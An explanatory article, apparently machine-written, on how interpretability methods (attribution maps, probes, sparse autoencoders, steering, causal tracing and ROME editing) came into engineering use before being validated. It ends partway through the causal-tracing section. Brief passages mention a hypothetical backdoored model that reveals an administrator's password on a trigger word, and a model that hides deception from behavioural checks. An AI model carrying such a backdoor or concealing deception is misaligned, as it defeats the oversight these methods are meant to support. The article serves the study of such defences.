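# Interpretability methods used as engineering tools before they are validated

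## What interpretability methods are and what it means to validate one

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained model has learned and why it produces its outputs. Engineers choose a model's design and training procedure, but the procedure finds the numbers that make the model perform well. Models need explaining because engineers can inspect every one of those numbers and still not know how the model works.

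Researchers built many interpretability methods to study models. Engineers then used them for practical tasks, such as finding bugs, catching lies, correcting a wrong fact, changing a chatbot's manner, and helping a company decide whether to release a model. The task a method is used for is its role. Validation is evidence that the method performs its stated role under the conditions in which people will use it. In several cases, this evidence came years after engineers began using the method.

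### Inside a neural network

A neural network does arithmetic in a series of steps called layers. An input, such as a sentence or a photograph, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own set of numbers, called weights, and passes the result on. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations, which depend on the input. For example, a language model uses the same weights to process "The capital of France is" and "My cat is asleep", but its activations differ.

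A transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, has a list of numbers for each word or word fragment in the text. Each layer adds its results to these lists instead of replacing them. Most of the methods below read from the lists or write to them.

Anyone with access to the model can record all of this exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Working out what the numbers mean is the hard part. A single unit in the network (a neuron) often responds to several things that people see as unrelated, so researchers cannot just list what each neuron stands for.

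### The main methods

An attribution method takes a model, one input and the model's output, and gives each part of the input a score. For example, if a model that sorts restaurant reviews labels "The food was not good" as negative, the method might give "not" a high score and "food" a score near zero. For a photograph, the scores form a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map. One common way to score a pixel is to calculate how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. The scores don't show what the model did with the input between its first and last layers.

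A probe predicts some property from a model's activations. To build one, researchers run the model on labelled examples, such as reviews that people have marked as positive or negative, record the activations at one layer, and train a small classifier to predict the label from them. The probe can then score a new review from the model's activations alone. Researchers usually keep the classifier very simple, because a powerful one might infer the property from other information in the activations. They also have to choose the property in advance, which *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review of the method, treats as an inherent limit.

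Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without naming the property first. An SAE is a small two-layer network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a large dictionary. The first layer computes which latents are present and how strongly, and the second adds them together to rebuild the original activations. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many latents at once. A person or another language model then looks at the passages that activate a latent most strongly and proposes a label. If the passages all contain Python code that opens or saves files, the label might be "Python file operations". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats every such label as a hypothesis until somebody has tested it.

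Steering changes a running model's behaviour by shifting its activations along a chosen direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes a hypothetical medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then backs down when the patient says it was probably stress. To correct this, an engineer writes pairs of statements, one that holds to an assessment under pressure and one that gives way. The steering direction is the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of statement. The engineer adds it at one layer while the chatbot replies, which should make the chatbot stand by its advice more often. The weights don't change, so the engineer can switch the steering off.

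Model editing adjusts a model's weights to make one specific change to its behavior. In another example from the same survey, a model on a website reveals the administrator's password whenever a secret trigger word comes before the question. The editor looks for the layer that most strongly links the trigger to the password, and adjusts the weights there so that the model ends its reply instead of revealing the password. Everyone who later uses the model gets the edited version, including any side effects.

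### The jobs people give these methods

The table lists the roles roughly in order of what a mistake costs.

| Role | What people do with the output | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | Choose what to investigate next | Research time spent on a false lead |
| Debugging | Decide what is wrong with a model and what to repair | A repair in the wrong place, while the bug survives |
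| Detecting | Flag or block particular replies | Harmless replies blocked, harmful ones missed |
| Editing or steering | Change how the model behaves | Damage to behaviour that nobody meant to touch |
| Supporting a release decision | Judge whether a model is safe enough to deploy | A dangerous model in public use, and misplaced confidence in it |

The order is rough, since a missed alarm in a hospital can do more harm than a botched edit to a chatbot's knowledge of football. But generally, the further down the table a role is, the more happens before anyone checks the method's output. People expect to test a hypothesis, so they usually reject a wrong one after the next experiment. After a release, the next test may not come until the model is in public use.

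The same method can fill several of these roles, but success in one is not evidence of success in another. Probes show this most clearly. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) used artificial datasets that controlled how much a property of the text mattered to the model's task. Even when the property was random noise with no bearing on the task, probes recovered it from the activations considerably better than chance, so the model had encoded it incidentally. A probe that reads a concept from activations therefore shows that the information is there, but not whether the model uses it. That may be enough for someone who only wants an alarm, but an engineer who deletes the concept to change the model's behaviour may find that nothing happens. Barez and colleagues accordingly count early detection and generating hypotheses among the proper uses of probing, but reject claims about what a model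 uses or whether it is safe if they rest on probes alone.

A direction that can steer a behavior may not be suitable for detecting it. If adding a direction to a model's activations makes it refuse more requests, the direction influences refusal. However, it may do so by disturbing several things at once, or through a pathway that the model does not normally use. A refusal detector needs a direction that is active whenever the model refuses without steering, and the experiment does not establish this.

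Labels on directions and latents are also easy to trust too much. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early language model. People looked at the sentences that most strongly activated a given direction and described what they had in common. Their answers differed dramatically depending on which dataset the sentences came from. A bad label does little harm if researchers use it only to guide further work, but if a safety alarm relies on it, the alarm may detect something other than what the label describes.

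Release decisions raise a different problem because they often depend on what an analyst did not find. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that examines 30% of a model's computations, finds no mechanism for deception, and concludes that there is none. Even if the team's method has a good record of finding deception in the computations it is applied to, the mechanism could be in the other 70%. The survey recommends stating the claim together with its coverage, for instance that no such mechanism was found among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores. That claim is honest, but it is much weaker support for a decision to release.

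### Where the worry began

Researchers have complained about the gap between what these methods promise and what anyone has shown since about the start of the current wave of research. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected that papers called models interpretable without saying what they meant by it or what it was for. The stated motives included trust, finding causes, coping with new conditions, informing human decisions and fairness, which Lipton argued are not a single aim. Even trust has more than one meaning. A good accuracy test can give people confidence that a model is accurate, and an explanation adds nothing to that. But trust can also mean feeling at ease with the model, which an explanation can bring about without being true. Lipton warned that tuning explanations to satisfy an audience may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones.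 He asked researchers who offer an after-the-fact explanation to set a clear objective and show evidence that the explanation achieves it.

A year later Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned the complaint into a scheme for testing. Much of the evaluation they saw relied on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of test in its place:

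- Real people do the real task. If a method is for helping doctors diagnose patients, doctors make diagnoses with it, and the researchers compare its explanations with ones that humans wrote.
- People do a simplified task. Lay volunteers might see an explanation and an input, and try to predict what the model will output.
- No people take part. Researchers score explanations on a numerical stand-in for quality, such as how few elements an explanation contains. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had already validated the type of model in question.

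Their central rule was that the claim should match the test. Somebody who claims that a method helps doctors catch errors has to show doctors catching errors, and a high score for brevity is not enough. The scheme assumes a human reader, but the rule also applies to detectors and steering vectors, which can operate without one.

Lipton observed that people ask for interpretations when ordinary test scores miss something they care about. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly argued that explanations have to help with safety because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Sorting letters by postal code needs no explanation, because people have tested it thoroughly and can live with its mistakes. Demand for interpretability is therefore strongest where people have the least independent knowledge of the right answer, which is also where a method's output is hardest to check.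 Researchers can partly address this by planting a known flaw in a model and seeing whether the method finds it, but they then have to argue that the planted flaw resembles naturally occurring ones.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) renewed earlier calls for rigour after researchers had found technical faults in several established approaches. In 2026, Barez and colleagues found that researchers still often validate methods by intuitive plausibility. They also called the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer "largely untested".

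### What "does it work?" can mean

Part of the trouble is that people combine at least three questions when they ask whether a method works, and a method can succeed on one while failing on another.

Validating an interpretability method partly means checking whether its explanations are faithful, meaning how far they match what the model actually computes. Lipton discusses a system in which one model plays a game and a second model, trained on human players' explanations, puts the strategy into words. The second model could become very good at sounding like a player without describing why the first model made its moves. Readers cannot detect this by judging how sensible the explanation seems, because the second model was trained to sound sensible.

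Another question is whether the method helps with the task more than something simpler would. Sharkey and colleagues set the highest standard, which is a fair comparison with the relevant alternatives on real tasks not chosen to favor the method. They found such comparisons uncommon. Barez and colleagues report that writing an instruction into the prompt often controls a model better than intervening on its internals. They also report that activation oracles, models that describe another model's activations in words, have not yet clearly helped automated agents that investigate models. However, a simpler method usually looks only at what a model says and does, and a model that hides something might pass such a check while its activations reveal it. A method that loses to a baseline on today's ordinary cases might therefore still win on cases like these, but its supporters have yet to build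 them and show that it does.

Finally, validation has to check whether the method still works under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the data it was built and tested on. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The prediction was correct in the records because doctors had treated the patients with asthma more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would get less treatment and the prediction would stop being true. Interpretability methods that learn from data run the same risk. According to Barez and colleagues, steering directions from one dataset often weaken on related tasks. A direction that has stopped working raises no error, and the model keeps answering, so the engineer sees nothing unusual.

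The answers can differ for a single tool. For example, a probe trained to detect lies might learn to measure length if the lies in its training data happened to be short and the honest answers long. It would score well on test examples from the same source, perhaps better than a person reading the replies, so a simple comparison would favour it. But it would be a false account of how the model represents lying, and it would miss long lies. Conversely, a perfectly faithful account of how a model adds two numbers doesn't help an engineer whose model gives bad medical advice.

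How much each failure matters depends on what the method is used for. The operator of a detector doesn't need a correct explanation of why it flags a case, as long as it keeps flagging the right ones. Someone debugging a model does need a faithful explanation, because an unfaithful one leads them to fix the wrong part of the model.

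## Attribution maps as a way to debug models

To debug a model with an attribution method, an engineer looks at which parts of an input scored highly and judges whether they should matter. If the highest scores for an arthritis diagnosis fall on the hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray, the engineer has probably found a fault. This works only if the scores depend on what the model learned and the engineer can recognise the fault from them. Researchers tested both conditions, mostly on image classifiers, after people had already begun to debug with these methods.

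### How the methods compute their scores

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂F/∂xᵢ, which measures how a slight change in one pixel affects the model's output. Here F is the output, such as the model's score for "dog", and xᵢ is one number in the input, such as the pixel's brightness.

The gradient can miss inputs that matter. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger inputs. When the input is 2, changing it slightly doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1 instead of 0.

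Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so its average is ½. Multiplying that by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a program adds up the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line. The scores depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero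 for every black pixel, so black pixels score zero however much the model relies on them.

LIME doesn't need gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain any classifier from its inputs and outputs alone. To explain the verdict on a restaurant review, LIME makes many copies of the review with random words deleted and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula g, with one weight per word, to the model's outputs f by minimising

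Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

where z is an altered copy and π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original. The weights are the attribution scores. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words. The formula only has to match the model near this one input, and a different review gets a different formula.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Imagine adding the input's features one at a time and recording how much each one changes the output. The change depends on which features are already there, so the rule averages over every possible order. For a feature i among M features, the result is

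φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. One version, Kernel SHAP, estimates the scores with a local fit like LIME's, using values of π(z) that make the answer come out as this average.

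These methods can disagree even on very small problems. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is 0 and 0, and the actual inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives the first input all the credit, because it is the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the actual inputs. The game-theoretic rule gives each input half, because neither raises the output while the other is 0. Both sets of scores add up to the model's output of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, say that preferring one method over the other is somewhat subjective. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many disagreements between methods to choices like these, which users rarely see, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

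The inventors of two of these methods defended them with proofs. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one set of scores of their type satisfies three properties they considered desirable. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, turned to such properties because no experiment they could think of could distinguish a badly behaved attribution method from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test image. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness and offers new sets of properties that single the method out. But even a flawless proof of this kind concerns how a method divides up credit, so only an experiment can show whether an engineer who reads the scores finds more bugs.

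### From the husky to the software library

The LIME paper contains the best-known example of attribution as a debugging tool. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then predicted "wolf" for any of 60 other photographs that had snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, whatever the animal looked like.

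They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labeled one husky in snow as a wolf and one wolf without snow as a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a feature it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same photographs, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

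That is a large change, though the experiment made such a change fairly easy. Snow is easy to see and name, the students already knew about misleading correlations, and nearly half of them had thought of snow without help. All of them saw the same bad classifier, so the experiment couldn't show whether the explanations would also have made them distrust a good one.

The methods were also easy to adopt. Lundberg and Lee published a code library with their paper. LIME worked on existing classifiers without modification. It could explain a prediction from a large random forest, a common type of non-neural model, in under three seconds on a laptop. Integrated gradients needed only a few calls to a function that deep-learning software already provided, and Sundararajan and colleagues described it as easy for "even novice practitioners". They also presented debugging networks as one of its benefits.

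For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt and colleagues interviewed people at a range of organisations about how they used explanations. Most deployments served machine-learning engineers debugging their own models, and few served the people affected by the models' decisions.

### Scrambling the model

An attribution map that helps to debug a model should change when the model changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this requirement into two null tests, and researchers later applied the idea to sparse autoencoders.

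The weight randomization test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. After each step, the tester recomputes the map for the same image and compares it with the original. The label randomization test shuffles the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trains a new network on them. A large network can memorise the shuffled labels (these networks passed 95% accuracy on their training data), but it does no better than guessing on new images. A map that looks the same for this network as for a properly trained one cannot explain how images relate to their labels.

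A small example with invented numbers shows how a map can seem to survive the scrambling. The image has four pixels, and the model multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. The gradient for each pixel is therefore its weight, while integrated gradients with a black baseline gives its weight times its brightness.

| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient, trained | Gradient, random | Integrated gradients, trained | Integrated gradients, random |
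|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 3 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 8 | −1 | 2 | −8 | 16 |
| C | 1 | 4 | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 3 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

Two maps can be compared by ranking the pixels by score in each and calculating the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Ranked by the size of the gradient, ignoring the sign, the order is C, D, A, B for the trained model and D, A, B, C for the random one. The correlation is −0.2, so scrambling the weights does change the gradient map. Ranked by the size of integrated gradients, the order is A, B, C, D for both models, and the correlation is 1, because the bright pixels rank highest whatever the weights are. The scrambling shows up only in the signs of B and C, which both flip. Taking signs into account in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.2, but a heat map that shows only the size of each score hides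 the change.

Adebayo and colleagues saw the same pattern in real networks, including Inception v3, a large image classifier whose weights they randomized in 17 stages. The gradient map changed, and so did the map from GradCAM, a coarser method that works from one of the network's last layers. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages, even though the signed rank correlation had fallen to zero almost immediately. The maps from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM did not change, however much of the network was random. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided GradCAM multiplies Guided Backprop's map by GradCAM's.

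The maps that survived looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects in an image without using any model. People expect a good explanation of "bird" to pick out the bird, so an outline of the bird satisfies them. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that visual inspection is a poor guide to whether a map depends on the model, and that methods that fail the tests are unfit for debugging.

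There is some dispute about what failing the weight test means. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images and the task. It used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop passed on these pictures because it highlighted the relevant object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. This result weakens the case for rejecting a method everywhere because it failed on one set of images. But it doesn't justify judging maps by eye, and an engineer with ordinary photographs still can't assume that a neat outline has anything to do with the model. Passing the test also proves little, since a map can change with the weights and still lead the engineer to the wrong bug.

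### Planting bugs

A more direct test is to put a bug in a model on purpose and check whether attribution maps reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) did this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* because people were increasingly using explanations to debug models that assist doctors, but had little guidance on which methods suited which bugs. They sorted bugs by whether they arise in the training data, the model's weights, or the inputs the model receives in use.

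Adebayo and colleagues planted two bugs in the training data of a classifier that tells birds from dogs. One was a misleading background, made by pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting model could classify empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy. Most attribution methods highlighted the background. They measured this with structural similarity, which scores how alike two images look (1 for identical images, about 0 for unrelated noise). Against an ideal map that marked only the background, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of the gradient scored below 0.08. Against a more lenient target, which accounted for how each method scored the background on its own, all of them scored at least 0.78.

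The other bug was wrong labels on 10% of the training images. The methods were almost no help in detecting it, because the map for a mislabelled image looked much like the map for the same image from a model trained with the correct label, with similarities from 0.73 to 0.99.

Damaging a model's weights gave the same result as in 2018. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the layers nearest the output of VGG-16, another image classifier, the maps from Guided Backprop and several related methods barely changed. To test unsuitable inputs, they gave pictures of clothing to a model trained on handwritten digits and compared its maps with those from a model trained on clothing. The gradient maps had a similarity of 0.70, but the rank correlation between their pixels was 0.001. The maps would look related to a person, although their pixel rankings were unrelated.

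Fifty-four people then played the part of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and an attribution map, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Misleading background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
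| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The figures are median ratings, and SmoothGrad is a gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image. Participants firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but they said this was because its predictions were wrong, and the maps had no detectable effect. The maps did expose the misleading background, and most participants noticed that something unexpected was highlighted. Some still recommended the model, and those who saw integrated gradients gave it the same median rating as the sound model. So a method can pass the technical test for a bug and still not lead its user to the right decision. One limitation of the study is that people are good at recognising dogs. Users who cannot judge the predictions themselves might rely on the maps more, which could help or mislead them.

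### Faults that nobody suspects

The bird and dog experiment tested whether maps highlight a background that the researchers already knew about. An engineer who inherits a model usually doesn't know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations would help that engineer.

They used hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of each training set. To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the signal. They classified models that switched more than 85% of the time as relying on the signal, and models that switched less than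 10% of the time as normal.

When an image contained the tag and the model relied on it, the maps highlighted the tag, but they also tended to highlight the tag when the model ignored it. The table gives the similarity between each method's map and an ideal map that marks only the tag. In each cell, the first number is for a model that relied on the tag and the second is for a normal model.

| Method | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
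|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The gap between the two numbers matters more for debugging than the size of the first. There is hardly any gap on dog breeds, where the gradient marked the tag slightly more clearly when the model was not using it. An engineer who saw such a map would conclude that the model was using the tag, whether or not it was.

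Images without the tag didn't help either. Normal models and models that relied on the tag produced different maps for these images, at least with methods other than Guided Backprop. But an engineer normally has one model and nothing to compare it with, and a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. Blur was even harder to detect, and no method reliably revealed it even when the researchers knew it was there.

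Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, then rated dog-breed models on the same five-point scale. The researchers warned one group about possible misleading signals and told the other nothing. Without the warning, the faulty model's median rating was 4 among people who saw no explanation and 3 among those who saw any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations therefore made people less confident, but not enough to reject the model. With the warning, the median was still 3 for SmoothGrad, and only a method called TCAV brought it down to 2. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses, so somebody has to think of the hospital tag before TCAV can test for it.

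*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a different measure and argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown signals. The user study is harder to dismiss, because it measured the decision that debugging is supposed to improve.

### Attribution in biology

Biologists often use attribution to learn about nature as well as to check a model. If a network predicts whether a protein will attach to a stretch of DNA, the letters with the highest attribution scores might show where it attaches. This inference requires the map to be faithful to the model and the model to have learned the biology.

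Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, surveyed how genomics researchers check such readings. They used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025, and a manual check of 100 papers agreed with it 98% of the time. In 86% of the papers, researchers used a single interpretability method. Nearly half relied on judging by eye whether the results made sense, and only 2.81% tested them with laboratory experiments. Most reported one to three successes without saying how many other cases they had examined.

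The same team then ran a benchmark on five transcription factors, proteins that control genes by attaching to short stretches of DNA. They trained three genomic models to predict where each protein attaches, applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and LIME, and compared the results with binding sites that earlier experiments had located.

The methods disagreed with one another. Averaged over models and proteins, the highest rank correlation between any two was 0.373, and for one pair it was slightly below zero. The two methods whose top 20 positions overlapped most had about 13 in common. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that found similar disagreement outside DNA. It compared six methods on four other tasks, and the median correlation was below 0.5. Most researchers in the survey used only one method, so they could not have seen this disagreement.

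How well the methods recovered the true sites depended heavily on the protein. Zhou and colleagues took the stretch of DNA with the highest total score and measured how much of the known site it covered. On the one of their three models whose results they describe in most detail, every method did reasonably well for CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive site, with a median overlap above 0.5. The medians were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 for GATA1 and for MAX, which they had also picked as an easy case. For SP1 and TBP, the overlap was close to zero for the great majority of sequences with every method. Individual sequences where a map landed exactly on the site were still easy to find, so a paper could show three good examples from a method that usually fails.

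The attribution methods may not be to blame for the zeros. SP1 attaches in regions rich in the letters G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T. A model could predict well by measuring the overall mix of letters, in which case a faithful map need not mark the binding site. Zhou and colleagues also checked faithfulness directly by masking the highest-scoring letters. For SP1 and TBP, this hardly changed the prediction, so the maps had not identified what the model was using either. Relying on the mix of letters would be a shortcut worth knowing about, but a map that scores letters one by one is badly suited to showing it. The blurred backgrounds of 2022 may have gone undetected for the same reason. Ribeiro and colleagues foresaw this difficulty in the original LIME paper, noting that if a model calls photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, no patch of the photograph explains the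 decision.

### Faults that attribution did find

Attribution methods have also found bugs that nobody had planted. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism", with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the messages' headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The dataset was popular, and other researchers had published classifiers with the same weakness without noticing it.

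Ribeiro and colleagues confirmed the fault on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, where the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored lower on the original test, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%. They then asked people with no expertise in machine learning to read explanations and pick the classifier that would do better in the real world, and most chose correctly. People also did well with explanations from a cruder method, which deletes influential words until the prediction changes, but they did better with LIME.

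In another experiment, similar volunteers crossed out words that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. Accuracy on the web pages rose substantially after three rounds, which took each line of volunteers about 11 minutes in total. This is the best evidence for attribution as a debugging tool, because people repaired a model and the repair held up on data that neither they nor the model had seen. The experiment had no comparison group that picked words from a plain list, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to LIME.

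Integrated gradients exposed a different kind of fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target. Sundararajan and colleagues saw that the method gave several atoms in a molecule identical scores even though they had different neighbours. They inspected the network's design and found that it failed to combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so it treated atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds as interchangeable.

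The methods' inventors reported both cases, so the cases may not be typical. In both, the people reading the scores already knew what a sensible answer looked like. "Posting" clearly has nothing to do with God, and a chemist expects an atom's neighbours to matter. Unlike a pixel, a single word or atom also means something by itself. The investigators went beyond the scores to establish the fault, testing the classifier on new data in one case and reading the network's design in the other.

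Attribution maps served here as a source of hypotheses. This use demands less of the maps than diagnosis does, and the later experiments mostly do not undermine it. The 2022 experiments by Adebayo and colleagues also support using the maps to check a visible signal that the engineer already suspects, on images that contain it. Because of the false alarms, the engineer would also need to see the map for a model known to ignore the signal. It would then be simpler to paste the hospital tag into clean X-rays and count how often the diagnosis changes. The researchers had used this test, which requires no attribution method, to establish which of their models relied on the tag.

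## Causal tracing as a guide to editing facts

The hospital-tag test works because the tester changes one thing and watches the result. Activation patching does the same inside a model. The tester runs the model on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks how the output changes. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching used to look for the layers where a language model recalls a fact. Its inventors used it to choose which weights to edit to make the model give a different answer, and many later editing methods did the same.

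### Tracing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the method. Take a model that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". The tester runs it in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the tester records every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the tester adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the prompt is about, so "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
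3. In the restored run, the tester adds the same noise, but at one word and one layer puts back the activations from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The tester repeats the third run for every word and layer. The score for each position, its indirect effect, is how much of the right answer comes back:

IE = P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

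When Hase, Bansal and colleagues traced this prompt in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.462, that would recover half of what the noise removed.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last fragment of the subject's name ("le" in "Needle"), recovered 8.7 points. They then separated each layer into attention, which copies information between words, and the feed-forward part, or MLP, which processes each word's list of numbers separately. At the subject's last fragment, the effect of the MLPs peaked at 6.6 points and that of attention at only 1.6.

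These maps depend on the tester's choices. Testers usually restore a block of adjacent layers, such as five or ten, so a trace does not single out one layer. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that corrupting the input can push activations outside the range the model normally produces. They add that measuring effects in raw scores instead of the probabilities computed from them can change which components rank highest.

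### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Meng and colleagues inferred from the traces that MLPs in the middle layers store facts. They proposed that these MLPs take in a subject and output stored information about it, which attention in later layers copies to the end of the prompt. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), therefore changes the weights of one middle-layer MLP.

An MLP has two weight matrices, and ROME treats the second, W, as a lookup table. Its input is a key, k, which represents the subject, and its output is a value, Wk, which carries facts about the subject. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME first finds the Space Needle's key, k\*. It runs the model on the name with various short random texts in front, and averages the inputs to W at the last token of the name.

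Next it searches for a value, v\*, that will make the model answer "Paris", adjusting the MLP's output step by step until that answer becomes likely. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

Finally, ROME replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, which is what "rank one" means. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, so the Space Needle's key now produces the new value. Any other key k also gets some of the change, namely (v\* − Wk\*) multiplied by

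(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

If this ratio is 0.1 for another landmark, that landmark's value shifts by a tenth as much. C is meant to keep this spillover small for keys that are common in ordinary text.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from false statements like this one. After the edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for practically every fact, and for 96.4% of reworded prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, where the answer should not change, it still gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, against 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning (ordinary further training on the new fact) also changed nearly every answer, but the true answer then had the higher probability on only 40.4% of the prompts about similar subjects.

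They also tried ROME at every combination of layer and token. Edits made at the subject's last token in the middle layers generalized best to reworded prompts, with a peak at layer 18. This roughly matched the causal traces, and they took it as evidence of an understanding "not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how". Their argument for the design was that restoring the middle layers brings the fact back, which means those layers store it, so an editor should change it there.

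### Does the traced layer make the better edit?

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. But if tracing shows where to edit, it should also show where to edit each individual fact. A fact that tracing locates at layer 17 should be easier to change at layer 17 than at layer 5.

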